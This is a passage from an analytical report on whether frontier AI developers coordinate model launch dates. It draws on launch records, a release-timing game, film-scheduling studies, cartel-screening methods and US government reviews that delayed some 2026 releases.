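The releases took slightly longer than the often-repeated "72 hours". Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday 1 September, and Google and Meta launched models the same week. OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that business customers and Pro subscribers began to get access a day later. Astra's release date is therefore 4 September.

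Holidays could lead rivals to launch at the same time without an agreement, but the launch record only partly supports Altman's explanation. In 2025 none of the eight leading developers launched a language model between 7 August and 19 September, which looks like a summer break. In 2026 all eight launched at least one between 8 July and 13 August. OpenAI's only launch in that period was GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so the explanation may fit OpenAI better than the others. The timing is also a little odd, because the cluster came in the week before Labor Day (7 September), the public holiday that traditionally ends the American summer. Perhaps the companies wanted to make their announcements before the long weekend.

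Holidays affect launch timing around the New Year, when all eight developers went about six weeks without a launch, but they can't determine the day or hour of a launch.

There are also signs that OpenAI was paying attention to Anthropic. TechCrunch reported on 1 September, the day Fable 5.1 came out, that Astra was on the way (linked in Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI announced the model two days later and said it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026).

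A developer can answer a rival quickly by announcing a model before most people can use it. The announcement gives customers a reason to wait before switching, and it is much easier to bring forward than a full release. But OpenAI may have opened access to Astra in stages purely out of caution, because it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. A government review can also change release dates, though the American review of Astra was voluntary, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026).

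The early September launches are therefore compatible with a shared calendar, rivalry or coincidence. A leaked schedule would help distinguish these explanations. If it showed that OpenAI had chosen its 3 September date in July, Anthropic's launch on 1 September could not have been the reason for that choice.

### A price war on one afternoon

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of each other. Days earlier, both companies had publicly called for slower development of the most advanced models. *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) had the subtitle "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier."

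The companies competed mostly on price in these launches. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 performed as well as its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. OpenAI priced its new models at half the promotional price it was charging for GPT-5.6. Nolan quoted Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, as saying that the two companies were in a price war that was making it harder for them to profit from AI.

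The chance to undercut a rival's prices would be a good reason to follow its launch within hours, since price is the one part of a launch that a company can change in minutes. OpenAI's prices did turn out lower than Anthropic's, but OpenAI must have planned most of its price cuts beforehand. It credited them to improvements in caching (reusing earlier computation) and in how it runs its models, which take more than a few hours to develop. It could still have adjusted the final figure late.

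Each company could also have expected the other's launch without a leak. OpenAI often follows a flagship with cheaper versions, so its competitors could have expected some within weeks of Astra. Anthropic sometimes announces models in advance. When it released Opus 5.5, it said that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would arrive "over the coming weeks", and they came out on 28 September and 7 October. Competitors can learn the month and sometimes the week of a launch from such announcements, which makes a shared day much more likely than if companies kept their plans private.

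Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Instead, they release a new one that does the same work for less, and the price of a given level of quality fell by about 70% a year in this way. The OpenRouter data count a switch to the cheaper model as a loss to a newer model. Zhang and colleagues' finding that price competition accounted for almost none of the share that models lost is therefore consistent with a price war. Opus 5.5 fits this pattern exactly. A developer that wants to lower its prices usually has to schedule a launch.

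### Hurrying out GPT-5.2

A release made in response to a rival's launch can come weeks later. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Google's model. News reports at the time said OpenAI had hurried it out in response to Gemini 3, after Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff.

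The intervals between OpenAI's releases fit those reports. Based on the dates in *GPT-5.3-Codex*, Headless Mode's short history of the series, GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, GPT-5.2 came 29 days after that, and GPT-5.3-Codex came 56 days later. Google took the lead during the shortest interval. Three intervals aren't many, and the whole industry was speeding up at the time, which might also explain the short interval, but the next one was longer.

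Pre-training a frontier model takes weeks or months, so OpenAI must have had GPT-5.2 well under way before Gemini 3 appeared. In 23 days a developer can do little more than cut short the last round of refinement, compress testing or bring forward the release date, which leaves the model somewhat less polished than it would otherwise have been. Developers can therefore respond to a rival's launch by releasing a model a few weeks early, but they can't build a new one in that time.

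This makes the six days between the launches of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 hard to interpret. Anthropic could have moved its date after seeing Google's launch, but it could hardly have changed much else. It may have had its own deadline, since Opus 4.5 launched on Monday, November 24, one of the last good days to launch before December because Thanksgiving was that Thursday.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, one week after Claude Opus 4.7, an interval Axios mentioned in the first sentence of its report. A week is too short for OpenAI to have built or even finished a model in response, though the order of the releases may suggest that it did. At most, OpenAI chose the release date for a model that was nearly ready.

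### Do companies keep finished models in reserve?

A company that releases a model within days of a rival's release may already have had it ready. This suspicion grew in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July.

Some commentators have speculated that American developers keep trained models in reserve, ready for release whenever a competitor advances. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared two Chinese launches in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Taboga found the sequence of events in July consistent with such a strategy but added that no public evidence confirms it.

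Kimi K3 gave Anthropic a reason to respond. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, placing third and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Developers pay for models by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 4.8. Running the whole index on Kimi K3 cost 35% less, even though it used an unusually large number of tokens. Opus 5 then entered the index in first place with a score of 61, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI.

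Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still led Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the index, though at a much higher price. The pressure was on Anthropic's cheaper Opus line, and the company released a new Opus. That release is consistent with a deliberate response to Kimi K3, but equally consistent with an ordinary product schedule, since Opus was the obvious line to update next.

The timing is also less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic had launched models on 28 May, 9 June and 30 June. Opus 5 followed on 24 July, 24 days after the previous launch, compared with earlier intervals of 12 and 21 days. A rival's release on a random date between 28 May and 24 July had a 42% chance (24 days in 57) of being followed by an Anthropic launch within eight days, so it could easily have looked like the trigger even if the two were unrelated.

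Opus 5 was surely close to finished when Kimi K3 came out, since eight days leave little time for more training, safety tests and preparations with cloud companies. But a developer that launches every three weeks always has something close to finished, so this doesn't make Opus 5 a reserve model. A reserve model in the stronger sense would have passed its tests and had servers to run on while the company waited for a competitor to move. The internal models that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged aren't clear examples, because a company can keep a model for its own research without planning to sell it.

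On the same assumption as before, a developer that held a finished model back for twelve weeks would lose about half of the market share the model would have had, as well as the revenue from those weeks. A developer whose current model leads the market might still prefer to wait until a rival catches up, because a new model would take some customers from the current one. When older models lost share, between a tenth and a third of it went to newer models from the same developer.

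Any company that holds a finished model for a few days loses only a small percentage of the model's share and can choose when to launch. Such short waits are probably common, and they are enough for rivals to launch within hours of each other. The February pair fits a short wait better than a long one. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 only twelve days before the launch, so Anthropic is unlikely to have been holding a finished model since the autumn.

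Firm evidence would have to come from inside a company. Dated records of the last change to the model and the last safety test would show how long the company waited to release it, and messages from that period might show what it was waiting for. A shortage of servers would produce the same delay for a different reason. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

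### Investors are watching too

Moonshot also had investors to consider when it launched Kimi K3. In the days after the release, reports said that the company was seeking to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its recurring revenue of $300 million a year. A company seeking that valuation has good reason to show investors a model near the frontier before selling shares. The order of events fits this motive, though Moonshot could also have launched simply because the model was ready.

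In July, investors appeared to punish companies that fell behind. Between the close of trading on 15 July and the close on 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI, which had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until then, fell by 35.1%, and those of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell by 17.1%. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't listed, but futures on their expected shares, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Taboga warned against treating any of these falls as the effect of Kimi K3, because companies were reporting earnings that week, investors were already revaluing chip makers, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. The futures may also have traded too thinly for their prices to be informative.

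Even a small fall in its valuation would matter to a company about to raise money, because it would have to sell its shares at a lower price. Its managers would therefore want to follow a rival's success quickly with one of their own. This is a plausible reason for Anthropic to launch Opus 5 in July rather than August.

Impressing investors is a much weaker reason to answer a rival within the hour than within a few days. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model at a fraction of the price, on 20 January 2025. Share prices moved mainly between the 24th and the 27th, after outsiders had tried the model and published their analyses. Markets reacted to Kimi K3 almost immediately, but a funding round or stock listing takes weeks or months, so a company with one under way would lose very little by answering a rival a day later.

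## How could secret coordination on launch dates be detected?

To recognise a secret agreement on launch dates, an investigator needs to know what the dates would look like without one. A shared date proves little, because rivals can launch in the same hour without agreeing on anything. It helps more to ask what the companies would gain from an agreement. Competitors form a cartel to raise their joint profit, usually by giving up something costly that competition had forced on them. Zhang and colleagues, who measured how quickly models lose customers, also built a small mathematical game in which two developers decide when to release, and found that a cartel in that game releases less often.

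### Release or wait

The two developers are again Alder and Birch. Research steadily improves the best model that either could put on sale. Each month, both decide at the same time whether to release. A developer that releases pays a fixed cost for work such as safety tests and setting up servers, and its product catches up with the best possible model. A developer that waits pays nothing and falls one more month behind.

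Customers then choose between Alder's model, Birch's model and an open-weight alternative that improves as fast as the research does. Zhang and colleagues estimated from OpenRouter sales how strongly customers respond to capability. With their figures, Alder's market share is roughly

e^(−0.24a) / [e^(−0.24a) + e^(−0.24b) + 0.37],

where Alder's model is *a* months behind the best possible one and Birch's is *b* months behind. Every month of delay cuts a model's weight in this formula by about a fifth.

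Suppose a release costs 0.6% of the market's annual revenue, each developer keeps 60% of its sales as profit, and both models are three months behind. Alder and Birch then have 36% of the market each. If only Alder releases, its share jumps to 54% and Birch's falls to 26%. The extra 18 points earn Alder about 0.9% of the market's annual revenue each month at first, so the release pays for itself in about three weeks. Ten of those points came from Birch, so a cartel running both companies would count only the eight that came from the open-weight alternative and would need about seven weeks to recover the same cost. The cartel therefore has less reason to release and waits longer.

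Zhang and colleagues calculated how often the developers would release in the long run. They fixed a release rule for Birch and computed Alder's most profitable choice for every combination of delays up to 36 months. They then computed Birch's best reply to Alder's new rule, and repeated these steps until neither company had a reason to change its rule. For comparison, they solved the game for a cartel, which chooses both companies' releases to maximise joint profit, and for a planner who also counts the benefit to customers. The first three rows below give each developer's releases per year.

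| Cost of a release (% of annual market revenue) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1–3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing developers | 6 | 4 | 4 | no stable answer | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cartel | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.5–2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Planner | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Median months from a rival's release to one's own, under competition | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | 5 |

At a cost of 0.6%, each developer releases four times a year under competition, three times in a cartel, and 12 times under the planner. Under another of the study's estimates, customers gain less from better models, and the planner's figure falls to six.

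The competing developers never release in the same month, because taking turns in the lead is more profitable than staying level. Three equal developers each have 27% of the market. One that pulls ahead by three or four months of progress has 46%, and one that falls equally far behind has 14%. Those two shares average 30%, more than the 27% each has when they are level.

Zhang and colleagues report how often the cartel releases models but not in which months. The example with Alder and Birch suggests that the cartel would also spread its releases out, because one release raises the pair's joint share by eight points and a second in the same month adds only four more. To detect a cartel of this kind, an investigator should therefore look for a drop in the number of releases, not for same-day launches.

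### Where the game falls short

Real developers don't behave like the two in the game, which would never launch in the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched a model in seven of the 13 months from July 2025 to July 2026. The game divides time into months, so it can't explain the choice of a day or hour. It also has only two companies, which are identical and care only about sales. It leaves out other reasons to launch, such as wanting headlines or having a conference booked.

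The calculation also fails to reach an answer for release costs between 1% and 3% of annual revenue, because each company's best reply keeps changing in response to the other's. This gap covers much of the realistic range, since Zhang and colleagues put the real cost between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent. For costs of 4% or more it does reach an answer, but a cartel is then almost indistinguishable from competition. At 6%, competing developers release 1.2 times a year and cartel members 1.1 times.

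Releases can also become rarer for innocent reasons. In a simpler version of the model, a single company keeps improving an unreleased model while its rivals stand still. It launches when

g × G′(Δ) = r × [G(Δ) − r × F].

Here Δ is how much better the unreleased model is than the one on sale, G(Δ) is the extra yearly profit from releasing it, and G′(Δ) is how fast that profit grows as Δ increases. The unreleased model improves at rate g, the interest rate is r, and a release costs F. The left side is the gain from letting the model improve a little longer, and the right side is the loss from delaying the profit. When F rises, the company waits for a larger improvement, so if safety testing became more expensive, every developer might release less often without communicating with the others.

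### What film studios do

Film studios also have to choose release dates, and the record of their choices is much longer. *Seasonality and Competition in Time* (Einav, 2002) studied 1,956 films that opened across the United States between 1985 and 1999. The opening date is one of the main ways studios compete, because ticket prices hardly vary from film to film and the average film earns almost 40% of its cinema revenue in its first week.

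Studios save their biggest films for holidays, so full cinemas on Memorial Day weekend in late May could mean either that more people want to go out or that the films are better. Einav separated the two effects by following each film for up to ten weeks. A film's audience normally shrinks at a fairly steady rate, so if many films lose fewer viewers than usual in the same week, demand that week must be high. About half of the seasonal swing in sales came from the films themselves. Underlying demand peaked later than the studios' big releases did, and it was surprisingly strong on Labor Day weekend, which studios avoided.

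Einav then modelled the choice of dates as a game. For each of 60 holiday seasons, the three biggest films chose one after another among five weeks around the holiday. The chance that a film picked week *w* was

e^(η × π(w)) / the sum of e^(η × π) over all five weeks,

where π(w) is the audience the film could expect that week, given its rivals' dates. The number η measures how well expected audiences explain the studios' choices, and it would be zero if the dates were random as far as the model could tell. When Einav calculated audiences from underlying demand, η was close to zero. When he used the seasonal pattern of total ticket sales instead, η became clearly positive. Studios seemed to treat a busy weekend as proof of high demand, even though their own best films had made it busy.

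*Not All Rivals Look Alike* (Einav, 2010), the published version of the research, concluded that film releases were too clustered around big holidays and that moving some by a week or two would raise revenue. The earlier paper also estimated that revenue would rise by at most about 14% "if all distributors were to collude" and rearrange the calendar, and part of that gain would come from correcting the studios' mistake about demand. For films, then, bunched dates are a sign that companies are chasing the same weekends, and a cartel would spread the releases out.

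Studios can also avoid each other's release dates without colluding, because they announce them months ahead. More than 60% of the films in Einav's data changed their announced date at least once, mostly by no more than a month. Two films starring Leonardo DiCaprio were due to open on Christmas Day 2002 until Miramax moved one of them, *Gangs of New York*, to another date. *Strategic Microscheduling of Movies* (Dürr, Engelstätter and Ward, 2017) estimated that rescheduled films earned about $6 million more than they would have on their original dates. *The Role of Commitment in the U.S. Movie Industry* (Morozov, 2015) found that some studios announce early and rarely move, apparently to deter rivals from opening on the same weekend.

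Dürr and colleagues also compared film release dates with chance, as a test of AI launches would need to do. They simulated 500 calendars in which each film's date was independent of the others. In the real calendar, weeks with six or more new films were rarer than in the simulations, and weeks with three to five were more common. The researchers describe the studios as coordinating, but studios could produce the same pattern by rescheduling in response to public announcements.

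Einav's finding that releases are too clustered seems to contradict this one because the two studies weighted films differently. Dürr and colleagues counted every film equally, whereas Einav gave more weight to big films, which crowd onto holidays while smaller films fill the other weeks. Studies of AI launches could conflict in the same way if one counted every model and another counted only flagships.

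AI developers rarely announce an exact launch date in advance, so they have fewer innocent ways than film studios to avoid launching on the same day. If their launches coincided much less often than chance predicts, that would be more suspicious than the same pattern among studios. But since July 2025, same-day AI launches have been slightly more common than chance predicts.

### How authorities look for cartels

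Competition authorities call a statistical search for signs of a cartel a "screen". Harrington and Imhof, in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (2022), distinguish structural screens, which look for markets where a cartel could easily form, from behavioural screens, which look for traces of one that already exists. A structural screen would give a mixed result for frontier AI. The small number of companies makes collusion easier, but fast-growing demand, differences between products and frequent server shortages make it harder. Harrington and Imhof have little faith in structural screens because most markets that look ideal for a cartel probably don't have one.

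Behavioural screens usually examine prices. Members of a frozen perch cartel charged about 19% more during the cartel than after it ended. The standard deviation of their prices rose from 2.2% of the average price during the cartel to 9.5% afterwards. Costs varied only slightly less during the cartel, so they can't explain why prices were so much steadier. Steady prices are an example of a "collusive marker", Harrington and Imhof's term for a pattern that fits collusion better than competition.

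A sudden change in behaviour can also reveal a cartel, especially when the cartel collapses. In Mexico, the prices that a public health provider paid for insulin and calcium were high and stable until a cartel of suppliers broke up, and then they dropped sharply. A cartel of Japanese paving companies gave way to open competition whenever its members failed to agree or an outsider joined the bidding. The winning bid was between 91% and 95% of the highest bid allowed in 123 of 139 tenders, and it was the lowest bid allowed in the other 16.

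Collusion sometimes produces a pattern that seems to make no sense. Harrington (2021), in *Cartel screening is for companies law firms and economic consultancies*, recalls that dealers on the NASDAQ stock exchange quoted prices such as 10 and 10¼ but avoided 10⅛. At first nobody could explain this, but it turned out to be a simple way for the dealers to keep a wider gap between their buying and selling prices and so make more profit.

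According to Pachnou and Westrik's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022), authorities mostly use such findings to open an investigation or to decide which case to pursue first. No single screen catches every cartel, so Competition Policy International (2023) recommends combining several. *Value of screening tools in cartel cases* (2023) describes false alarms as a bigger problem than missed cartels, because authorities waste resources investigating innocent companies.

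A cartel that knows about a screen can try to avoid triggering it, and price cartels often raise prices gradually for this reason. They can't hide completely, because they have to charge more eventually to profit from the agreement. AI developers who agreed to release less often would have the same difficulty, since fewer releases would be the purpose of the agreement. But they could still hide any pattern in the dates. For example, two companies could agree on a month and then each choose a day at random, and they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

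### A screen for model launches

A fair test would begin with a written plan, made before the investigator looks at any launches. The plan would specify the developers and models to include, one definition of the release date, one time zone, and the pairs of companies under suspicion. Naming the pairs in advance limits false positives. Eight developers form 28 pairs, so a test that flags 5% of innocent pairs would flag one or two on average if it covered them all and none had coordinated.

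The investigator would next build a null model, which describes the launches that would occur if the companies ignored each other. One simple way is to move each launch at random by up to three weeks in either direction, keeping it on the same weekday and roughly preserving each company's overall pace. The investigator would discard any shuffle that put two of a company's own launches unrealistically close together, and would repeat the process 10,000 times. If only 1% of the shuffled calendars had at least as many shared dates as the real one, chance would be a poor explanation for the overlap.

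The shuffling should account for conferences, holidays and government clearances. A launch at a company's own conference should keep its date while rivals' launches move, and no launch should be moved into a holiday week when nobody launches. If a government office cleared two models on the same day, both launches should keep their dates, because moving them would make an ordinary coincidence look remarkable. The investigator must list such events in advance, because almost every week contains one, and someone who searched afterwards could explain away any cluster.

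Researchers should test for too few shared dates as well as too many. They should run the test twice, once with every model and once with only those near the frontier, for the reason the film studies show.

Turn-taking can look like collusion, because companies that rig bids often agree on whose turn it is to win. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to take turns. Each had nine launches from August 2025 to July 2026, excluding the two dates they shared. After 13 of the first 17 launches, the next one came from the other company. If the order were random, they would alternate at least that often only about 4% of the time.

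But competitors can also take turns without any agreement, as the rivals in Zhang and colleagues' game do. Even two companies that ignored each other would alternate more than a random order predicts if each needed a month or two between its own launches, because the other would often launch during that gap. A screen for coordinated launches should therefore give turn-taking very little weight.

Unexplained gaps between launches are more useful evidence. Suppose several developers that usually launch every month or so all stop for a quarter, with no holiday, chip shortage or new regulation to explain it, and then all launch within a few days. This would resemble the Japanese paving companies' switches between restraint and open competition. A burst of launches when an agreement breaks down might be the clearest evidence that it existed, because companies that have fallen out no longer coordinate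 to hide it.

A comparison group would help rule out causes other than coordination. In *Behavioral Screening*, Harrington (2015) suggests asking whether companies behave differently than they would if they were competing. If American developers slowed down while Chinese developers kept their usual pace, a worldwide technical obstacle would be an unlikely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups face different rules and have access to different chips.

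The strongest sign would be rivals holding back finished models at the same time. Outsiders can sometimes estimate when a model was nearly ready. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenRouter has listed some models under its own name before their release and identified the real developer later. A few safety reports also give the date when testers first received a version. The time from the earliest of these dates to the release roughly measures how long the model waited. If two rivals' waits lengthened in the same month and ended in the same week, an investigator would have good reason to ask why. One long wait wouldn't be enough, since a company acting alone also holds a model back until the improvement justifies the cost of a release.

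### How many years of data would it need?

The size of the effect largely determines how long a test has to run. Assume that launches are otherwise independent and that the investigator knows exactly how often they would occur under competition. To catch a real agreement 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test needs roughly

[1.24 / (√c − √k)]² years,

where *c* is the yearly count under competition and *k* is the yearly count under the agreement. In the game with a release cost of 0.6%, two competing developers make eight releases a year between them and a cartel makes six. The square roots are 2.83 and 2.45, so the test needs about 11 years.

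The other rows in the table use real launch rates. The first three are for an agreement that would cut releases by a quarter, as in the game, and the last three are for one that would add one or two shared dates a year.

| What the investigator counts | Per year without an agreement | Per year with one | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases by the two developers in the game | 8 | 6 | 11 |
| Releases in the top tenth for capability, whole market | 11 | 8.25 | 8 |
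| Releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, all models | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| Dates shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, two added | 0.5 | 2.5 | just over 2 |
| Dates shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, one added | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Same-day pairs among eight developers, two added | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Extra shared launch dates are much easier to detect between two companies chosen in advance than among all eight, because a single pair rarely matches by chance. An investigator who instead searched all 28 pairs for the most suspicious one would need about four years, rather than two, to detect two extra shared dates a year.

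Most of these figures are optimistic, because nobody knows the competitive rate exactly. If the investigator had to estimate it from an earlier period without an agreement, the tests that count releases would need about twice as long both before and after the agreement began, so the 11 years would become about 22 years before and 22 after. Regularly spaced launches would shorten the test, since their counts vary less than those of random launches, but probably not by enough to offset the doubling.

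The market is also changing too quickly to provide a stable baseline. Developers now launch models more than twice as often as they did in 2023, so the growth would have hidden an agreement that cut releases by a quarter over that period.

Within a few years, a screen could therefore catch a crude agreement to share launch dates, but such an agreement would have little commercial benefit. An agreement to release less often would raise profits, and it could easily go unnoticed for a decade.

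### Messages, embargoes and informants

Even a very strong statistical result wouldn't show how the companies came to behave alike, so evidence of that has to come from people and records. An OECD background paper explains that economists see collusion wherever companies share expectations that keep prices above the competitive level, whereas the legal question is what the companies did to form those expectations, usually by communicating.

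The most direct evidence would be a message in which an executive at one developer proposes a launch date and an executive at another accepts it. A message that only reveals a date is harder to interpret, because the rival may use it to launch first. Investigators would have to find out whether the sender expected something in return.

Embargo records could show how a company learned of a rival's plans. Press offices keep their emails to reporters, and cloud companies know when they scheduled an announcement and who could see it. Anthropic's publishing system may well have recorded when someone made the reported 15-minute change on 5 February 2026. If a reporter had asked a revealing question just beforehand, the change would look like a reaction to a leak. If OpenAI had sent a message instead, it could be evidence of coordination, depending on what it said.

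Investigators would also need internal records showing when each model was finished. Any delay after a model had passed its tests and had servers to run on was a choice. Internal messages may show whether the developer was waiting for an innocent reason, such as an unfinished pricing page, or because a rival had promised to hold its own release until September.

Companies hide such records, so authorities often depend on insiders. In November 1992, Mark Whitacre told the FBI about a worldwide lysine cartel. Until then, competition authorities had given little thought to global cartels. The US Department of Justice had only a handful of international cartel investigations in 1993, but by 2000 it had about 30 grand juries investigating such cartels.

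Harrington and Imhof credit part of that growth to leniency programmes, which spare a company some or all of its punishment if it confesses and helps the authorities. The first to confess usually gets the best terms, so each cartel member has to worry that another will go first. In South Africa, a statistical screen of the cement market gave the authorities grounds for a dawn raid, an unannounced search of company offices. The raid prompted cement companies to apply for leniency, and convictions followed.

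Leniency would work less well for launch dates if companies doubted that an agreement about them was illegal, because they would expect little punishment. Employees might come forward anyway. Hundreds of people may know when a model is due, including testers, engineers and staff at partner companies, and many of them would notice if a finished model went unreleased for months. Few would know the reason, though, because two executives could agree by telephone without telling anyone else.

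Competition authorities can open investigations without waiting for an informant. The OECD's *Detecting Cartels for Ex Officio Investigations* (2024) describes intelligence units and industry monitoring as ways to find cases that authorities can open on their own initiative. For AI launches, an authority could ask each developer every quarter for its planned and actual launch dates and the reason for each change. One year of these records would probably be more informative than ten years of public launch dates.

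An outsider without investigative powers can establish the day of a launch, and often the minute. Prices, test scores, leaks and the dates in safety reports are also public. With this evidence, an outsider can show that a pattern is unlikely to be chance, and can sometimes rule out an explanation, such as that a company built a whole model in response to a launch one week earlier. But an outsider can't see changes to private schedules, finished models that nobody has mentioned, or conversations between executives. The lack of a scandal doesn't show that developers aren't coordinating, either, because, as Harrington and Imhof point out, we can't tell from the cartels that authorities discover how many they miss.

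## How far do governments decide when models are released?

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and delayed the public launch of OpenAI's next model. Earlier that month it had set up a review scheme for new models, but the scheme was voluntary and officials had not yet worked out its details. Government influence over launches could be the common cause of some simultaneous releases.

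### The executive order of 2 June

The US government was already testing models before release. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic began in 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

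Two weeks later President Trump invited technology executives to Washington to watch him sign an executive order on 21 May. Axios' *Two hours that changed AI* reported that the order would create a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government 90 days before release. The White House then abruptly postponed the signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

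The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the draft, but it gives the government up to 30 days with a model instead of up to 90. Some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day testing as mandatory, but Axios had reported a voluntary scheme.

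Under the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The tests behind that decision are classified. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together.

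Many press accounts say instead that the 30 days come before public release. The difference matters because the order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners have the model before everyone else. Thirty days is also a maximum, so officials could finish in a week. The order therefore doesn't set a release date or a minimum wait.

The administration completed the detailed framework by early August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sources described parts of it to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. It also reports that officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

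That last request could lengthen delays. If officials tested an early version, the developer could continue post-training during the review, which might then not delay the release. Reviewing a nearly finished model would delay the release by most of the time the review takes. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies that met officials at the White House on 4 August accepted the arrangement anyway.

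Under the order, a developer that declines faces no penalty, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Forlini (2026) noted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that this leaves it unclear how the administration would enforce the scheme. But the government has other powers over AI companies, and it used one ten days after Trump signed the order.

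### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, after weeks of testing its safeguards with the US government and others. Officials had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac. Amazon researchers then used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, which its safeguards should have prevented.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic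 could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The legal basis was export control, and the voluntary order played no formal part. The Commerce Department normally uses export controls to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, and giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic wrote that the government had cited "national security authorities" without giving details of its concern.

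Anthropic called the flaw narrow and argued that other public models could find the same weaknesses. It added that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed.

Officials controlled when Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came back. On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. They lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It had been offline for 19 days. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on future releases, so the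 episode could affect the company's later launch dates.

### The restricted rollout of GPT-5.6

In the week Trump signed the order, OpenAI said it would comply, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). By late June, the company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month.

The White House's cybersecurity and science and technology policy offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

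On 26 June OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

OpenAI was responding to a request and Anthropic to a legal order, but the difference may have been small in practice. Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval from government agencies, according to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*. Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously, because Lutnick's department had taken a rival's best model off the market less than two weeks earlier.

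OpenAI received permission for a public launch on Thursday 9 July, Engadget reported in *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The preview had begun on 26 June. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched to everyone that day, the government delayed the public release by 13 days. OpenAI still seems to have had some influence over the timing, since Altman had told staff at the start that he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later.

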